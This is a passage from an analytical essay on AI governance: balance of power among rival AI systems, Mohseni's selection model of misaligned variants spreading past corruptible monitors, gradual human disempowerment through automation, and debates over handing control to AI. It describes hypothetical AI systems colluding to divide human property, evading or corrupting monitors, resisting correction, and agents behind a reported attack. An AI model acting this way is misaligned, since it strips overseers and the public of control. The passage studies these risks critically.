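Barak and Amodei both reject government by AI. Zvi quotes Amodei as writing that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". One way to keep an AI enforcer from becoming a government is to limit what it can do alone. It might be allowed to freeze a suspect system for a day but need a human judge's approval for anything longer. However, the judge would depend on evidence the enforcer gathered, and an enforcer that could freeze thousands of systems at once could do a lot of damage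 in a day.

### Whether rival systems would check one another

People could try to avoid a single powerful enforcer by relying on many rival AI systems. If three systems hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's computing power, any two together are stronger than the third. A system that tried to dominate would give the other two a reason to unite against it.

Rivals can also notice problems that a system's owner misses. The security entrepreneur Zack Korman, debating Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, suggests that another company might tell OpenAI that it had lost control of its AI, and that the government could then destroy the machines. Something like that warning came in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Shapira doubts that anyone at the AI companies has a working stop button.

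A balance of power protects the powers that take part in it but may not protect anyone else. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, and none wanted another to gain too much. They kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves in three stages, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state. Rival AI systems could likewise agree to divide what people own among themselves.

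AI systems may also be better than human governments at making such agreements. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that AIs will be more capable than people at negotiating and at building tools for coordination. It presents this as good news because aligned AIs might agree to slow down a dangerous race that people couldn't stop. The same skill would let misaligned systems cooperate against people instead of competing with each other.

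The balance could also tip quickly. If two systems start equal, and one doubles its abilities every four months while the other takes five, the faster one will be twice as capable after 20 months. A stable balance therefore needs either similar rates of progress or an agreement that limits the leader.

### Which AI systems spread

Even if most AI systems start out obeying the law, the lawbreakers might multiply faster. Mohseni models this as a kind of natural selection in which AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x_a to people, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

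σ · q < x_a

The left side is what a variant expects to lose by breaking the rule, and the right side is what it saves. If a variant keeps an extra 5% of its resources in each period by breaking the rule and loses 50% if caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%, for the aligned variants to win.

If monitors catch only 8% of rule-breaking variants, the rule-breakers keep 96% of their resources on average, compared with 95% for aligned variants. This small advantage compounds. Starting with 1% of all AI resources, the rule-breakers would hold half after about 440 periods, compared with about 90 if there were no detection at all. If a period is a week, that is more than eight years with detection and less than two without it, so even inadequate policing can delay their growth.

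The problem gets worse if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, because misaligned monitors won't report misaligned variants. Mohseni assumes that detection falls in proportion to the share of misaligned variants. Writing q₀ for the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, the tipping point is

z = 1 − x_a / (σ · q₀)

Misaligned variants die out if their share is below z and take over if it is above z. In the table, the gain stays at 5% and the penalty at 50%.

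| Detection rate when every monitor is aligned | Share of misaligned variants above which they take over |
|---|---|
| 12% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 80% | 88% |

A detection rate of 12% would be enough with incorruptible monitors, but it leaves little margin for error when monitors can become corrupt. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Models from another developer might qualify, but only if they don't share the faults of the models they monitor.

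Mohseni also finds that one well-aligned AI is not enough. When several AIs care about people, each would prefer the others to provide for people's welfare, since all the AIs benefit from it. The AIs that give the most also grow more slowly than those that give little. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to what people need to live as well as before AI, or lower. Barak's aligned systems would therefore have to police every system with substantial resources for as long as such systems exist.

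These results assume that AI systems benefit from breaking the rules, which may not be true. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection favours uncooperative AIs, but EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as an open question. Its central estimate gives neither cooperative nor uncooperative systems an advantage, with a wide range of uncertainty in both directions. Developers and customers decide which models get copied, so the process may be more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild. Customers may well prefer a system that doesn't lie to them or expose them to lawsuits, but they are less likely to notice harm to other people.

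Mohseni counts lost customers as a sanction, so governments can enforce laws through markets as well as police. For example, they could require banks to refuse payments from AI systems that are unregistered or whose owners lack insurance. An unregistered system would then lose business whether or not anyone caught it breaking a rule. A registered system could still cheat in secret, so governments would still need monitors, but the monitors would know which systems to watch and whom to hold responsible.

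## How people could lose influence while every rule is obeyed

AI systems could leave people with very little influence without ever breaking a law. The law rarely requires a company to employ anyone, and governments rely on their citizens' work for practical rather than legal reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of people's influence comes from this reliance, and that automation could end it without any AI system seizing power.

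### How automation removes the need for people

People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments need their work. In August 1980 Polish shipyard workers had no way to vote out the communist government, but they could stop building ships. The strikes spread, and within weeks the government agreed to allow independent trade unions. It would have had much less reason to agree if the shipyards had been automated. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence that comes from being needed, because no society has ever been without it.

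CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic step with a company that makes hammers. Robots become faster than its line workers, and AI agents learn to do the office work. An owner who would rather keep the staff still has to match the prices of competitors who replace theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams won on efficiency but their output reflected human values less well, important work could drift away from those values. While such teams do the work, the company still employs people, but they may do little more than approve what the AI suggests.

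Governments depend on people for money and security. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government loses money when large numbers of people can't work. It also needs soldiers. The country lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam. A government that taxed data centres and defended itself with machines would lose these reasons to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. It might still do so from habit, legal obligation or kindness.

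Each loss of influence can make the next more likely. Workers who lose their jobs have less money to spend on political campaigns, while AI companies have more, and new laws may then favour further automation. Kulveit and colleagues include culture in this loop, since AI systems could come to write much of what people read and keep many of them company. They think people could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't secure even what they need to survive.

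According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people's loss of influence becomes permanent only when they have also lost every realistic means of getting it back. A country that automates its tax office can reverse the decision while former tax inspectors are still around to train new ones. Thirty years later, it might have nobody left who has done the job.

### Why comparative advantage does not set wages

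Comparative advantage may leave people some tasks even if AI is better at all of them, but it doesn't determine how much those tasks pay. If a dollar of computing does an hour's bookkeeping equally well, no employer has a financial reason to pay a bookkeeper more than a dollar an hour. In general, the hourly wage w can't stay above the cost of replacing the worker:

w ≤ p · c

Here p is the price of a unit of computing and c is the number of units it takes to do an hour of the person's work.

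While chips are scarce, comparative advantage can keep this ceiling high. Suppose the computing needed for an hour's bookkeeping could earn $40 in drug research. Its owner won't rent it out for less, so a human bookkeeper can earn up to $40 an hour. But high rents encourage companies to build more chips, which lowers p, and better algorithms lower c. If c fell by two-thirds each year and p stayed the same, the ceiling would drop from $40 to about $1.50 in three years.

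The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) showed that in an economy where computing can do all valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to replace people. Write H for the amount of computing that would replace all human work, and Q for the amount the economy actually has. In a simple version of his long-run result, output is proportional to Q + H, so workers' share of income is

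H / (Q + H)

The share is one half when Q equals H and 1% when Q is 99 times H. It shrinks towards zero as companies build more chips, even if wages stay constant. People could therefore earn as much as they do today and still matter far less to the economy. The political argument depends on this decline in their economic importance.

Wages may not give much warning. In one scenario from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), wages rise for years, because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse as machines take over the last of those tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can keep rising. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar rise and fall in a model of how firms combine people and AI. AI first makes firms larger, which raises the value of human coordinators, and then becomes good enough at coordination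 to lower it. If the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can suddenly eliminate the all-human firms.

The ceiling doesn't apply where customers specifically want a person, as they may with musicians, priests or carers. These jobs could be pleasant and well paid, but they depend on other people having money to spend. A strike by musicians would also worry a government less than a strike by dockers.

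### The evidence from oil-rich states

No country has yet run without its people's work, but some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, have relied on oil for most of their revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them as a warning and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. They give many of their citizens public jobs and free health care but little say in who governs, so they are a better warning about lost influence than about poverty.

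Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. The link also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy off opponents, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country richer without the education and specialised jobs that usually help people to organise. The first explanation is closest to the argument about AI.

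Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways. A country with weak institutions might fail both to become democratic and to develop any industry except oil, and oil would then be wrongly blamed for a problem that predated it. They therefore followed countries over much longer periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Generally, the countries did not, and in many of the tests resource wealth seemed to help democracy.

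Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies had kept most of the profits for much of that history. They found the harmful link again in the period after the 1970s, by which time many governments had nationalised their oil. This suggests that it may matter who receives the income from AI. If most of it goes to private companies, they may become independent of the public before the government does.

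The oil research makes the political step plausible but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one. Rich democracies with AI may look more like Norway than like a monarchy that found oil before it had a parliament. But an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, who might refuse orders. AI could replace soldiers as well as taxpayers, so it may weaken citizens more than oil did.

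### Whether people would let it happen

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they feared. He expects major social conflict as AI spreads, and suggests that the expectation of superintelligence alone might provoke it.

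Disempowerment might not happen smoothly, because people can protest. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. But protest works partly because governments need the protesters, so it probably works best early. A movement that formed only after wages had collapsed would have far less power than Polish shipyard workers had in 1980.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation through which AI systems could hold assets and pay for harm they cause. In response to the worry that this would disempower people, the paper argues that they will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the profits from automating human work would have to go somewhere under any alternative. But it acknowledges that an owner might find it profitable to let a successful AI spend some of the corporation's assets on the AI's own goals.

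Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. They don't staff factories or armies, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers expect to grow old themselves, and that the officials and soldiers who carry out election results are people. A law can protect people who have no economic leverage as long as somebody with power is willing to enforce it. That protection is much more secure if the machines that replace officials and soldiers are built to carry out election results than if they obey whoever owns them.

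Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. That seems likely while human supervision improves the results. Once supervision only slows a company down, competition gives managers a reason to drop it, unless the law requires every competitor to keep it.

### Shared ownership and decisions reserved for people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems gain, strengthening people's control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole economies and states aligned with human interests. Measuring influence is the easiest place to start. A government could publish the share of its revenue that depends on human work, or the share of official decisions that a person examined.

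A token tax would charge for each token of text that an AI model processes. The position paper on token taxes proposes that governments pass one before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. The money could replace lost wages. But a government that relied on a token tax would depend on AI for its income, as oil states depend on oil, and could still lose that incentive. A partial remedy, which some economists have proposed for oil, is to pay the money directly to citizens and then tax them, so that the government at least has to ask them for it.

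Shared ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend depended on a yearly decision by the legislature. Shares people owned personally would be harder to take away than a discretionary dividend. But many people might sell their shares, and even a secure income would give them little say over what AI companies do.

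The law could also reserve some decisions for people, such as criminal sentences, declarations of war and the dismissal of an elected government. This works only if those people have time to consider each decision. An official who has to sign 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Reserving a few important decisions and paying for staff who can investigate them would be better than requiring a signature on everything. A country that insists on slow human decisions in war may also worry that its rivals won't.

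### The silent consensus

Some people expect humans to give up control and think this could go well. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, calls that expectation *The Silent Consensus* in an essay that OpenAI published but that he says reflects only his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than people can, even people using AI. Its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball accepts that people might still live very well, but he wants them to keep what he calls human primacy.

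Ball's reasoning about markets is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, but he adds that many people in the industry privately accept the result. His remedy is harder to assess. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the October lecture behind the essay, reports that he favoured clearer limits on AI systems' power, restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred incentives for companies over outright bans, which might drive development underground. The article objects that this could give a small group a monopoly, and that everyone else might have no more influence than under AI rule.

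In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Teslo (2026) describes encountering the same expectation when she moved to San Francisco. An employee of a leading AI company told her that he would prefer to avoid permanent human disempowerment but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo asks how the consent of most of humanity figures in this. Her conversations can't establish how common the view is, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, denies holding it.

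In November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In a reply that Zvi quotes in full, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and wrote that nobody should sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished this from letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

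The distinction between giving AI a task and giving it control over policy is useful but hard to maintain. An AI that designs one drug is doing a task, but if AI systems choose which diseases to study, run the trials and advise the regulator, people may have given up most of their control over health policy without deciding to.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that no one voted to build it. When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he was open to "some kind of joint governance" by several democracies, which would take years to arrange.

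In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and it thinks every frontier developer should make the same commitment. The statement leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't describe how society would decide.

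### Whether the objectors have a plan

Zvi summarises the objectors' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but can offer nothing better than talk of democracy and the hope that wiser AI systems will help find an answer. The alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. In a post that Zvi quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" explains the instability by saying that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that the organisations that give more of themselves to AI have been the ones to succeed.

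In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) proposes an alternative in which many people run competing AI systems and use each other's systems to check their own. He thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk, but says he would reconsider if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Plural AI would make it harder for one company or ruler to control everything. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes each owner to leave more decisions to AI.

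Zvi's charge is fair against people who reject handover but want superintelligence soon, since they need some way to stop competition from eroding human control. It is weaker against people who would cap AI's abilities until one is found, because a cap is at least a plan, although nobody has shown how to enforce one for long. His own exception, an agreement not to build superintelligence, has the same weakness because it could also break down.

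### The case for handover

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander defends handover, the view that human interests "may be well-served by having aligned AIs in positions of control". He separates it from successionism, the view that AI should replace people even at the cost of their lives or interests, which he calls "very bad". He sees the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. "It's fine to automate service providers," he writes, and since politicians call the president a public servant, he sees no reason to exempt that job.

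Like the argument for gradual disempowerment, Alexander's first proposal starts from governments' need for workers and soldiers. Would-be tyrants can't succeed today because too many of those people believe in democracy. Once AI replaces those workers and soldiers, whoever commands the military systems could take over. If several officials had to approve every order, they could still take over by conspiring. Alexander would therefore make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. He accepts that this is already a form of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on the AIs' values.

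He calls this proposal "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Turkey's army long saw itself as the republic's guardian. In 1960 it overthrew an elected government in the name of the constitution, and the following year the new regime hanged the deposed prime minister. Guardians of a constitution have to decide when someone is violating it, and the Turkish army more than once decided that an elected government was. Well-designed AI soldiers might judge better, but if they judged badly, nobody could overrule them.

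Alexander next imagines a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" running for president against four human politicians. It can't lie, its only goal is to serve the public, and its views are closer to yours than any rival's. He asks whether you would vote for it. If all of this is true, someone who cares only about good government probably should. Alexander complains that people avoid the question by supposing that the AI must secretly be evil. But a voter would have to judge whether the description was true, and current methods can't establish a system's goals. He is more convincing when he says that human politicians are often bad and that people die because of their failures.

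In his third proposal, each citizen has an AI representative, trained on that person's views, which studies and negotiates every law. Citizens can override it and cast their own votes. This would leave people more control than an AI president would, and it might strengthen democracy, because few voters have thousands of hours to spend on legislation. But after years of not following the details, citizens might stop using the override.

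The most extreme case is a godlike AI that people have concluded is fully aligned. Teslo quotes Alexander as writing that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She wonders how anyone could determine that it was aligned. A mistake about its alignment could be permanent, unlike a mistake about an AI president, which might last four years.

### Whether people could hold a more capable ruler to account

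Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a much more limited arrangement than Alexander's last proposal. A superintelligent system has authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep everything else, can suspend or dismiss the system, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests from political theory and AI safety to this arrangement.

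| Test | What people need | Problem with a far more capable ruler | What Rost thinks would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons they can understand and accept | The real reasons may be beyond them | New political theory |
| Accountability | Information, explanations and effective sanctions | They can't evaluate the explanations, and it may evade the sanctions | Technical progress |
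| Corrigibility | The ability to correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it wanted to | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Effective ways to contest its decisions | It could interfere at will, even if it never does | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Limits on which decisions it takes | It seems better at everything, so its role grows | Better institutions |
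| Resilience | A society that still works if it fails | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Central banks pass most of these tests, although few voters could set an interest rate. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, economists on their staff can question the bank's explanations, and politicians can replace its governor. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work. Rost argues that they all require someone who can independently judge the bank's performance. If a ruler were far beyond human understanding, people might lose that ability, and several checks would fail together.

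He distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem, but the second would remain, because an AI limited to reasoning people could follow would lose much of the advantage they chose it for.

People can sometimes judge a ruler by results instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves, and they may be able to tell this from its record. This fits Alexander's view of the state as a service provider, and Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy. People can see for themselves whether they have enough to eat or whether the police have arrested their neighbours, but a claim that a costly policy prevented a war is harder to check because nobody can see what would have happened without the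 policy. A superintelligent ruler could also influence the statistics people use to judge it.

Rost's tests come from theories about people governing people, so a reader might suspect that any handover to AI is bound to fail them. He answers that not every existing institution fails them, and that they show which problems better design could solve. This is a reason to think the tests are useful, but it doesn't answer a defender of handover who rejects some of them. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit would say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Someone who cares only about results may be content with a kind master, but even they have a reason to want the power to dismiss a ruler, in case the results get worse.

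Rost thinks several AI systems that checked each other might prevent one failure from causing all of them to fail. He also suggests limiting an AI ruler to areas where people can judge the outcomes. Keeping it within those areas is difficult because if it does well in one, legislatures have good reason to give it another, and each transfer can be fully democratic. It may also act outside its mandate in a crisis, and people may approve afterwards because the action worked.

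The Roman Republic gave dictators full authority for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, whom Rost cites, took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, and the Senate approved both extensions. A legislature could likewise vote to stop reviewing an AI ruler's mandate, especially if the ruler had governed well.
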